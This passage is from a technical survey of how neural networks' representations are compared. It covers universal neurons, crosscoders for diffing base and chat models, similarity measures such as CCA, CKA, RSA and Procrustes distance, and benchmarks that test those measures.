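*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' prediction error, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. This shows that the models use these neurons, but ablating any sufficiently large group of useful neurons would also increase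 the error, so the fair comparison is with ablating the same number of other neurons.

The low percentage may mean that the models mostly learn different things. Or they may learn the same features but store them in different combinations of units, as superposition would predict, in which case matching single neurons would miss them.

### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder for each of two models and match the results afterwards. A crosscoder instead learns a single dictionary for both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it mainly to follow features across the layers of one model, then applied it to two models. For activations h_A and h_B on the same text, it computes

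f = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ + b_A and ĥ_B = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ + b_B

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Each feature i has one activation fᵢ but two directions, dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. The directions can differ completely, because features in the two models count as the same if they are active on the same inputs. In the earlier example, a feature that drives unit a would have the direction (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. The crosscoder could represent it as one shared feature even though no two units match.

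The length of each direction indicates how much the feature contributes to that model. For a base model and the chat model made from it by further training, the usual score is

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when a feature's chat and base directions have equal lengths, and 0.95 when the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features with Δ from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only.

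The form of the penalty affects this score. Lindsey and colleagues add the two lengths rather than taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For lengths 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1 and the square root is about 1.005, so the sum penalizes the shorter direction far more. This makes features specific to one model easier to find, but it can also create false ones.

Universal sparse autoencoders set a harder test of sharing. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, give each model its own encoder. At each training step they choose one model i at random, encode its activations, keep only the strongest features, and use these to reconstruct the activations of every model:

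loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − encodeᵢ(Aᵢ)Dⱼ‖

Aⱼ holds model j's activations and Dⱼ its directions. A crosscoder's encoder takes both models' activations as input, but here the features found in one model have to predict the others.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three vision transformers. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP learned from images with captions, and the third model was a classifier trained on ImageNet. They counted how often each feature was active in each model and measured how evenly the counts were spread across the models, using an entropy scaled from 0 to 1. Equal counts in all three models give 1, and equal counts in two with none in the third give 0.63. Over 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. A few features were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for lines converging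 in perspective.

A feature can be active equally often in all three models but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often the models activated it together. On average, these joint activations made up only 27 per cent of a feature's activations in DINOv2, 34 per cent in SigLIP and 33 per cent in the classifier. For the most important features, the share was 50 to 80 per cent.

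They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, and report a correlation of 0.63 between importance and the number of joint activations. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of importance, which depends on a feature's average activation. A feature that is active on more images will therefore tend to score higher on both measures.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with ordinary ones trained on each model separately. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the shared features had a similar direction in the separate dictionary, compared with none for random directions. They take the rest as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses. A second ordinary dictionary for the same model would be a better baseline, because two dictionaries may differ by chance.

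### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on narrower data, for example to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. It usually takes far less computation than the original training, so comparing the model before and after fine-tuning could be easier than explaining either version from scratch. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and its chat version. With the original crosscoder design, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only, but most were not specific to the chat model. The sparsity penalty can produce such false differences in two ways.

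In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. With fᵢ = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best length d for the base direction minimises (0.2 − d)² + 0.4d, which gives d = 0. The chat direction shrinks only to 0.8. The feature therefore gets Δ = 1, as if the base model lacked it.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs. If the directions have length 1 in both models, one shared feature adds λf(1 + 1) to the penalty. The two separate features add the same amount, λf + λf, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

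To detect both problems, they ask how well a chat-only feature would explain the base model's activations if it were allowed to. They find the multiple β of the chat direction that best fits each model:

β_base = argmin Σ ‖βf(x)d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.2. Running the same test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and on its reconstruction error shows which of the two problems occurred.

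Their fix is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero, and splitting a feature uses two of the fixed number of places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features that this crosscoder found passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's. They looked at the first nine tokens of a reply, where the two models differ most. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, a higher Δ didn't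 predict a larger effect.

Many of the chat-only features were interpretable. Several concerned refusals, one was active when the user stated something false, and another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations only at these markers worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

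The dictionary is far from complete. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that fine-tuning has made active on different inputs. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) instead starts with a dictionary trained before fine-tuning, then continues training the dictionary and tracks how its features change. This method suits comparisons between a model and its descendant, but not between two unrelated models.

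### Comparing models with different designs

A further difficulty with unrelated models is that a dictionary of limited size will favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models and an exclusive one helps with only one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that exclusive features tend to be active on many inputs and to have several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

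Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the first use of crosscoders on language models with different architectures. They divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. They reconstruct each model's activations using only its own features and the shared ones, so an exclusive feature is trained only to explain its own model.

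They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, reserving 5 per cent of the dictionary for exclusive features. They first had to align the tokens, because the two models split text differently. To check that the shared features corresponded, they took a direction that made Llama flatter the user and translated it into Qwen's activations through the shared part of the dictionary. The translated direction made Qwen behave in a very similar way.

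The exclusive features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Steering towards the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but steering away from it had no clear effect. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese Communist Party feature, and it was less exclusive. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

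Reserving part of the dictionary for exclusive features also produces false differences. In a test on artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it generally gave more false positives, some of them shared concepts labelled as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these errors for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. The errors would matter more in estimating how much two models have in common, since the researcher fixes the number of places for exclusive features before training.

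In real models, no one knows in advance which features are exclusive, so they tested exclusivity with a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate each feature's direction, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. Exclusive features from the divided dictionary were more likely than those from the standard crosscoder to lack an equivalent effect in the other model. A translation can also fail because the map is poor or the other model stores the feature nonlinearly, so the result is better evidence that the new dictionary improves on the old one than that any particular concept is missing from a model.

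## Measuring the similarity of two representations

A similarity measure takes two representations of the same n inputs, X with p₁ units and Y with p₂, and returns one score. Unlike matching units or features, it doesn't show which part of one network corresponds to which part of another. It can compare layers of different widths, and most measures are fast enough to run on every pair of layers in two networks.

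Choosing a similarity measure mostly means deciding which differences between representations to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list the changes that researchers most often treat as harmless. The narrowest is reordering the units. This is a special case of rotating or reflecting the whole representation, which is itself a special case of multiplying it by an invertible matrix. Researchers may also ignore a change of overall scale or a constant added to each unit. Nearly all the measures below start by subtracting each unit's average, which removes these constants.

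One small example will show how the measures differ. Y is the same as X except that its first unit is three times as strong:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Photo A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Photo B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Photo C | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Photo D | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) |

The four photographs form a square in X and a long rectangle in Y. X and Y count as the same representation only if the stretching doesn't matter.

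### Regression and canonical correlation

Linear regression predicts every unit in X from a weighted sum of the units in Y, much as Li and colleagues did when they predicted one network's units from another's. The score is the share of X's variance that the best weights B explain:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, dividing Y's first unit by 3 recovers X exactly, so R² = 1. The score depends on which representation predicts the other. If Y had only its first unit, Y would explain half of X's variance, but X would still explain all of Y's. Neuroscientists call this method linear predictivity and use it to compare networks with brain recordings.

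Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, treats the two sides alike. It looks for one weighted sum of X's units and one of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

It then looks for the next best pair, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, and continues until it has p₁ pairs, where p₁ is the width of the narrower layer. The usual summary is the average correlation, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁)/p₁, or the average of the squared correlations. For X and Y, both correlations are 1.

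Averaging CCA correlations over all directions gives trivial directions the same weight as important ones. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a 50-dimensional layer compared with two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger layers contain the same 50 directions, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful information in the other. CCA gives identical results for the two comparisons. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, which sorts each layer's directions by variance. It keeps enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance, runs CCA on those, and averages the correlations. For convolutional layers, a Fourier transform of each channel breaks the large matrices into small blocks, which makes an exact calculation practical.

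Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions but weighted them. In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA),

ρ_PW = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's units, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column for unit j. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the original units do. With correlations of 1 and 0.2 and weights of 9 and 1, the plain average is 0.6 and the weighted one 0.92. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the products and the correlations turns PWCCA into linear regression, so it is less different from the older method than it looks.

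### Why wide layers defeat these measures

Multiplying a representation by any invertible matrix leaves its CCA similarity to other representations unchanged. This is a problem when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. The first section covered the simplest case, where the two numbers are equal, and Kornblith and colleagues prove the general case.

Let X and Y be representations with n rows and p columns, where p ≥ n, and suppose the rows of each are linearly independent. We can extend X to a square, invertible matrix X′ by adding p − n rows that keep all its rows linearly independent, and extend Y to Y′ in the same way. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. A similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation.

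Suppose that, for two inputs and three units, X has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and Y has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Adding the row (0, 0, 1) to X gives the identity matrix, so if A is Y with the extra row (1, −1, 1), then XA = Y. The same construction works for almost any Y, including a random one. Centring the columns removes one dimension, so in practice the problem starts at n − 1 units for n inputs.

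Regression has the same weakness on one side, because a predictor with that many independent units explains any target perfectly. Researchers can guard against this by fitting the weights on some inputs and scoring them on others.

How often the theorem applies depends on how the researcher builds the matrix. For Zeiler and Fergus's first layer, CCA needs more than 290,400 images if each position in each channel is a unit, but only more than 96 rows if each channel is a unit. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to use CCA on flattened convolutional layers, but a much weaker reason to avoid it on narrow layers with plenty of data.

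### Comparing how two layers arrange the inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two representations without matching their units. The researcher computes how dissimilar every pair of inputs is in each representation, then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed RSA in 2008. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), its original purpose was to compare representations recorded by different brain-imaging methods.

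With squared distances, the six pairs of photographs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD) give 4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4 in X and 4, 36, 40, 40, 36, 4 in Y, and the two lists have a correlation of 0.59. A common alternative to squared distance is 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' activations. The choice affects what RSA ignores, because rotating a representation preserves all its distances but can change the correlations between inputs' activations.

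Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a similar table. XXᵀ has one entry per pair of inputs, the dot product of their activations. Multiplying the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding them up gives

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Comparing the inputs' similarities in this way is therefore the same as adding up the squared dot products between every unit in X and every unit in Y. Linear CKA divides by the two layers' own totals so that the score lies between 0 and 1:

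CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

In the example, YᵀX has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, XᵀX has 4 and 4, and YᵀY has 36 and 4. The score is (144 + 16)/(√32 × √1312), or about 0.78. The idea behind the score, kernel alignment, dates from 2002, and its centred form dates from 2012. The linear version equals a coefficient that statisticians introduced in the 1970s. Another version replaces dot products with a function that decreases with distance, which gives more weight to close neighbours.

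Kornblith and colleagues also wrote CKA in a form that makes its relation to CCA clear. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of X and Y (their directions of greatest variance, one value per input) and λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to the variance each explains, then

mean squared CCA correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA is CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Suppose one network multiplies the first unit of X by 100 and another multiplies the second unit by 100. The two layers contain the same information, and CCA gives 1, but CKA gives 0.0002. SVCCA gives 0 because it drops the low-variance direction in each layer and compares the remaining two, which are unrelated.

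Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left. Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966, and researchers later used it to align word vectors from different languages. For a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I,

min ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖*

where ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values, 12 + 4 = 16 in the example. After scaling both matrices to unit norm, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 16/√(8 × 40), or about 0.21. A narrower layer can be padded with zeros. Unlike the other scores here, the unsquared distance obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful for mapping many networks.

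| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any invertible matrix on the predictor; rotation and overall scale on the target | 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible matrix | 1 |
| SVCCA | Any invertible matrix, if it keeps the same directions | 1 |
| PWCCA | Overall scale, for the layer that supplies the weights | 1 |
| RSA, squared distances | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.59 |
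| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.78 |
| Procrustes, unit norm | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Squared distance 0.21 |

If Y were a rotated copy of X, every similarity in the table would be 1 and the Procrustes distance would be 0. PWCCA is unusual in that rotating a layer can change its weights, but the weights make no difference when every correlation is 1.

### The order in which layers settle

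Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to track how layers change during training. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a residual network, whose layers add their output to a copy of their input. They compared every layer at successive points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first, and the others followed roughly in order, except for the very top layers.

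This suggested freeze training, in which layers stop changing one by one as training proceeds. In a ten-layer network, layer 3 stops after 30 per cent of training, layer 4 after 40 per cent, and so on. The method saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

The pattern doesn't depend on SVCCA, which has since done badly at matching layers between separately trained networks. Using PWCCA and, with less clear results, plain Euclidean distance, Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent networks trained on text. Comparing a layer with its own later state is also easier than matching layers between networks, so SVCCA's poor results there cast less doubt on the finding.

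### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The second five all used the same shuffle. Every network reached almost zero training error. The researchers then measured the PWCCA distance between each pair of networks, layer by layer.

In the early layers, all the networks were equally similar, presumably because edge detectors help with any labels. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks differed from each other as much as they differed from the networks trained on true labels, even though they had all memorised the same answers. At the output, the networks within each group necessarily agreed on the training images, but only those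 trained on true labels also agreed on the test images.

Even among the networks that generalised, distances in the later layers were well above zero, so these networks hadn't converged on one solution. In another experiment, 200 networks with the same design but different starting weights and learning rates fell into five clusters, largely according to learning rate, although many had similar test accuracy.

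### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. They ran the same test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Its transformer results use activations taken after each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream.

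| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| CKA favouring close neighbours | 99.1 | 98.1 |

Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11 per cent of the time, so CCA and PWCCA were no more useful than guessing on the convolutional networks. This result made CKA the standard choice. The transformer results deserve more attention than they usually get, because CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points in the sublayer where Kornblith and colleagues took activations. This is probably because they used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units in a transformer layer, so the wide-layer problem didn't arise.

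CKA also worked between networks with different architectures. A deeper network's extra layers seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower one. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, had similar early layers but different later ones, and both were very different from untrained networks. Two networks shared only a small part of their representations. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, which is the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

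### Wide networks and deep networks

Wider networks seemed to learn more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard width, and the PWCCA distance within a group fell as width grew. The distance also had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. They suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without test data, but width may have caused both to change. Kornblith and colleagues found the same effect of width with CKA, which approached 1 in wide networks and did so at smaller widths in the early layers.

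Brown and colleagues, by contrast, found that matches between single units hardly improved in networks up to 32 times wider. The two results are compatible because CKA and PWCCA compare whole layers rather than single units.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width on CIFAR-10. They trained each design from ten random initializations and, to save memory, estimated CKA from batches of 256 images. In the large networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations. This pattern, which they call the block structure, appears as a bright square in a chart of CKA between all pairs of layers.

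The block structure appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, so even narrower networks developed it when trained on fewer images. Inside the block, one principal component explained most of the variance, and the layers preserved it almost unchanged. Removing that component from the activations nearly erased the block from the chart. Some of these layers were close to redundant, since linear probes gained little accuracy from one layer of the block to the next, and deleting parts of the network's middle stage barely affected its accuracy.

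Layers outside the block were similar across random starts, and across wide and deep designs at about the same relative depth. Layers inside it were very different between networks, even when only the random start changed. The rule that larger networks are more alike therefore holds only for some networks and layers. The meaning of the low scores is also somewhat uncertain, because when one component dominates, CKA mostly measures whether that component matches. Two networks could agree on everything else and still score low, as in the example with a score of 0.0002.

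Nguyen and colleagues also compared the outputs of deep and wide networks. A hundred deep networks and a hundred wide ones with the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to get different images wrong, more than chance would produce. On ImageNet, the wide design was slightly better at structures and landscapes (74.9 against 74.6 per cent) and the deep one at consumer goods (72.4 against 72.1). These differences are real but tiny, and neither follows directly from the CKA results.

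### Measures that keep more of the geometry

Rotation is harmless to CKA and Procrustes distance, but it destroys any information about what single units do. Soft matching, which Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams introduced in 2024, preserves it. It looks for non-negative weights P that link the units of the two layers at the lowest total cost:

min Σₖₗ Pₖₗ ‖xₖ − yₗ‖²

Each unit in a layer has the same total weight, which it can split among several partners. The six face units in the earlier example can therefore share five partners.

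Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, asked which measures can tell families of networks apart. They took 35 vision models trained on the same ImageNet data and grouped them by architecture and by whether training used labels. They scored each measure by

d′ = (average similarity within families − average between families) / typical spread

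RSA scored 3.95 for separating the families, linear CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59. Looser mappings such as linear predictivity separated them less well. That doesn't make linear predictivity a bad measure, because a measure of shared information should rate two families as similar if they encode the same information in different arrangements. Combining several measures into one network of similarities separated the families more sharply than any single measure.

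Suppose a set of photographs varies in only two ways, such as the angle of an object and the brightness of the light. The photographs form a two-dimensional sheet, which each layer of a network bends and stretches. CKA and Procrustes distance mix these two effects because they compare where the points end up in the layer. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) proposes metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares only the stretching.

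At each point p of the sheet, let J(p) hold the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the two input coordinates. The matrix

G(p) = J(p)ᵀJ(p)

gives the lengths and angles of small steps along the sheet, as measured inside the layer. For two networks with matrices G and G′, MSA solves Gv = λG′v for the largest and smallest λ, computes

d = 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max)

and averages d over the sheet. If one network leaves a flat sheet alone and another rolls it into a cylinder without stretching it, then G = G′ everywhere and d is 0, though the points are now in quite different places. If the second network instead stretches the sheet threefold in one direction, as Y does to X, the values of λ are 9 and 1, and d is 0.67.

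The main test used small networks that learned to sort points on a square into classes. Large starting weights produce "lazy" networks, which stay close to their random start, and small starting weights produce "rich" networks, which learn features of the task. Lazy and rich networks were nearly identical by Procrustes distance. By MSA, they were much less similar than two networks of the same kind with different random starts. The rich networks stretched the square near the boundaries between classes. In a memory task, a trained recurrent network was as similar by RSA to a trained network of another design as to an untrained network of that design, while MSA distinguished the trained network from the untrained one.

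Unlike the older measures, MSA needs the network's derivatives and a known, low-dimensional sheet of inputs. Ordinary photographs don't provide such a sheet, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest using small slices of the input space. The value of d is also unaffected by any enlargement that is equal in all directions, even if the amount varies from place to place. For inputs that vary in only one way, there is a single λ, so d is always 0.

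### Which measure suits which question

The measures ignore different things, so disagreement between them can be informative. For example, X and Y have a CCA score of 1 but a CKA score of 0.78, which means that the two layers hold the same information but weight its parts differently. Reporting only one score would hide this. A separate problem is that unrelated representations can score high by chance on most of these measures.

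| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Can a linear map recover one layer's activations from another's? | Linear regression, scored on new inputs |
| Do two layers hold the same information, whatever its strength? | CCA or PWCCA, with far more inputs than units |
| Do they share their high-variance directions? | SVCCA, or CKA if relative strength matters |
| Which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another? | CKA |
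| Does a network group inputs as a brain region does? | RSA |
| How far apart are two layers after the best rotation? | Procrustes distance |
| Do the single units correspond? | Soft matching |
| Do two networks stretch the same set of inputs in the same way? | MSA |

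## Testing the similarity measures

A similarity measure's definition determines which differences it ignores, but not whether its scores mean much on real networks. Nobody knows how similar two trained networks really are, so researchers have to test the measures against something else they know about the networks.

### Substitutes for a true similarity

*ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), describes two ways to test them. Grounding by prediction uses the networks' outputs. Networks that give different answers probably have different representations, so a good measure should give lower scores to pairs that disagree more. Grounding by design uses how the networks were trained. For example, a researcher might train five networks on true labels and five on random ones, and expect a good measure to rate two networks from the same group as more similar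 than two from different groups. Kornblith and colleagues' test, which looked for corresponding layers in networks with the same architecture, is also grounded by design.

Both approaches rest on assumptions that can fail. Two networks may have the same representation and disagree only because their final classifiers differ. Networks trained differently may still have learned much the same thing, and then a measure is right not to separate them. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence against a measure, and researchers need a pattern across many tests to conclude much.

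### Comparing distances with accuracy

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) mainly tested linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance. They wanted a measure to be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning it doesn't respond to other changes.

The specificity test compared all the layers in five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

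To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what was left to classify sentences as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the representation more than training from a different random start did. On the full last layer, the probe was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

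| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did badly because it depends on squared variances, so small components barely affect it. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 100 and twenty with variance 1. Deleting the twenty removes a sixth of the variance, but CKA between the old and new layers is still 0.999. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both layers to unit norm, is 0.17.

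Ding and colleagues then made the tests quantitative. They collected a set of representations, took the most accurate one as a reference, and measured how far each of the others was from it, both in accuracy and by each similarity measure. A measure's score is the rank correlation between its distances and the differences in accuracy. A score of 1 isn't realistic, because representations can differ in many ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't reflect.

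| What varied between the language models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Components deleted and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds for pre-training and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
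| Seeds for pre-training and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The third row comes from 100 BERT models that performed about equally well on ordinary test data but ranged in accuracy from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on the misleading pairs. All three measures partly predicted these differences in accuracy from activations on ordinary sentences alone. Some of the variation between random starts therefore reflects real differences in how the models behave, and a measure that ignored it completely would be worse.

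No measure did well in the last two rows, or on the 100 small image networks that Ding and colleagues tested on corrupted photographs. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three, though its average over the language tests was only slightly higher (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). Its consistency makes it a sensible default, but the difference is too small to justify abandoning CKA.

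### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi is much broader, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Four architectures process graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other. Three are language models (BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B), and seven are image classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers. The first two of ReSi's six tests are grounded by prediction and the other four by design.

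| Test | What differs | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only the training seed | Give lower similarity to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy |
| Outputs | Only the training seed | Give lower similarity to pairs whose predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Share of training labels that are random | Separate the groups |
| Shortcuts | How reliably an artificial clue in the input gives away the label | Separate the groups |
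| Augmentation | How heavily the researchers altered the training inputs | Separate the groups |
| Layer order | Distance between two layers of one network | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart |

Each group contains five networks. The measures compare only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test. For the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues added random clues to the test inputs, so that only networks that had come to rely on the clue would respond to it.

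No measure ranked first for all three types of network. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and 11th for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best for image networks, although few researchers use it. It finds each input's nearest neighbours in both layers, and divides the number of neighbours the layers share by the number that appear in either. If each layer has ten neighbours for an input and six are the same, the score for that input is 6/14, or 0.43. Measures based on neighbours also did well for graph networks. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

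The rankings hide a lot of variation. Here are some of the scores for BERT on movie-review sentences, then for ResNet18 on photographs. The first and last columns are rank correlations. In the other columns, 1 means every pair from the same group scored above every pair from different groups.

| Measure | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
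| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Jaccard | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

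PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but failed almost completely to order ResNet18's. All five measures separated image networks that relied on different shortcuts, but none did so reliably for BERT, a weakness that tests on image networks alone would not have revealed.

Small choices in preparing the data, such as whether to rescale it, also affect the results. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one of which first scales each representation to the same overall size. On one graph dataset, the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output, while the unscaled version had a correlation of −0.18. For BERT models trained on random labels, the unscaled version was much better at separating the groups, scoring 0.86 against 0.49. Overall size is evidently informative in some networks but interferes with the comparison in others.

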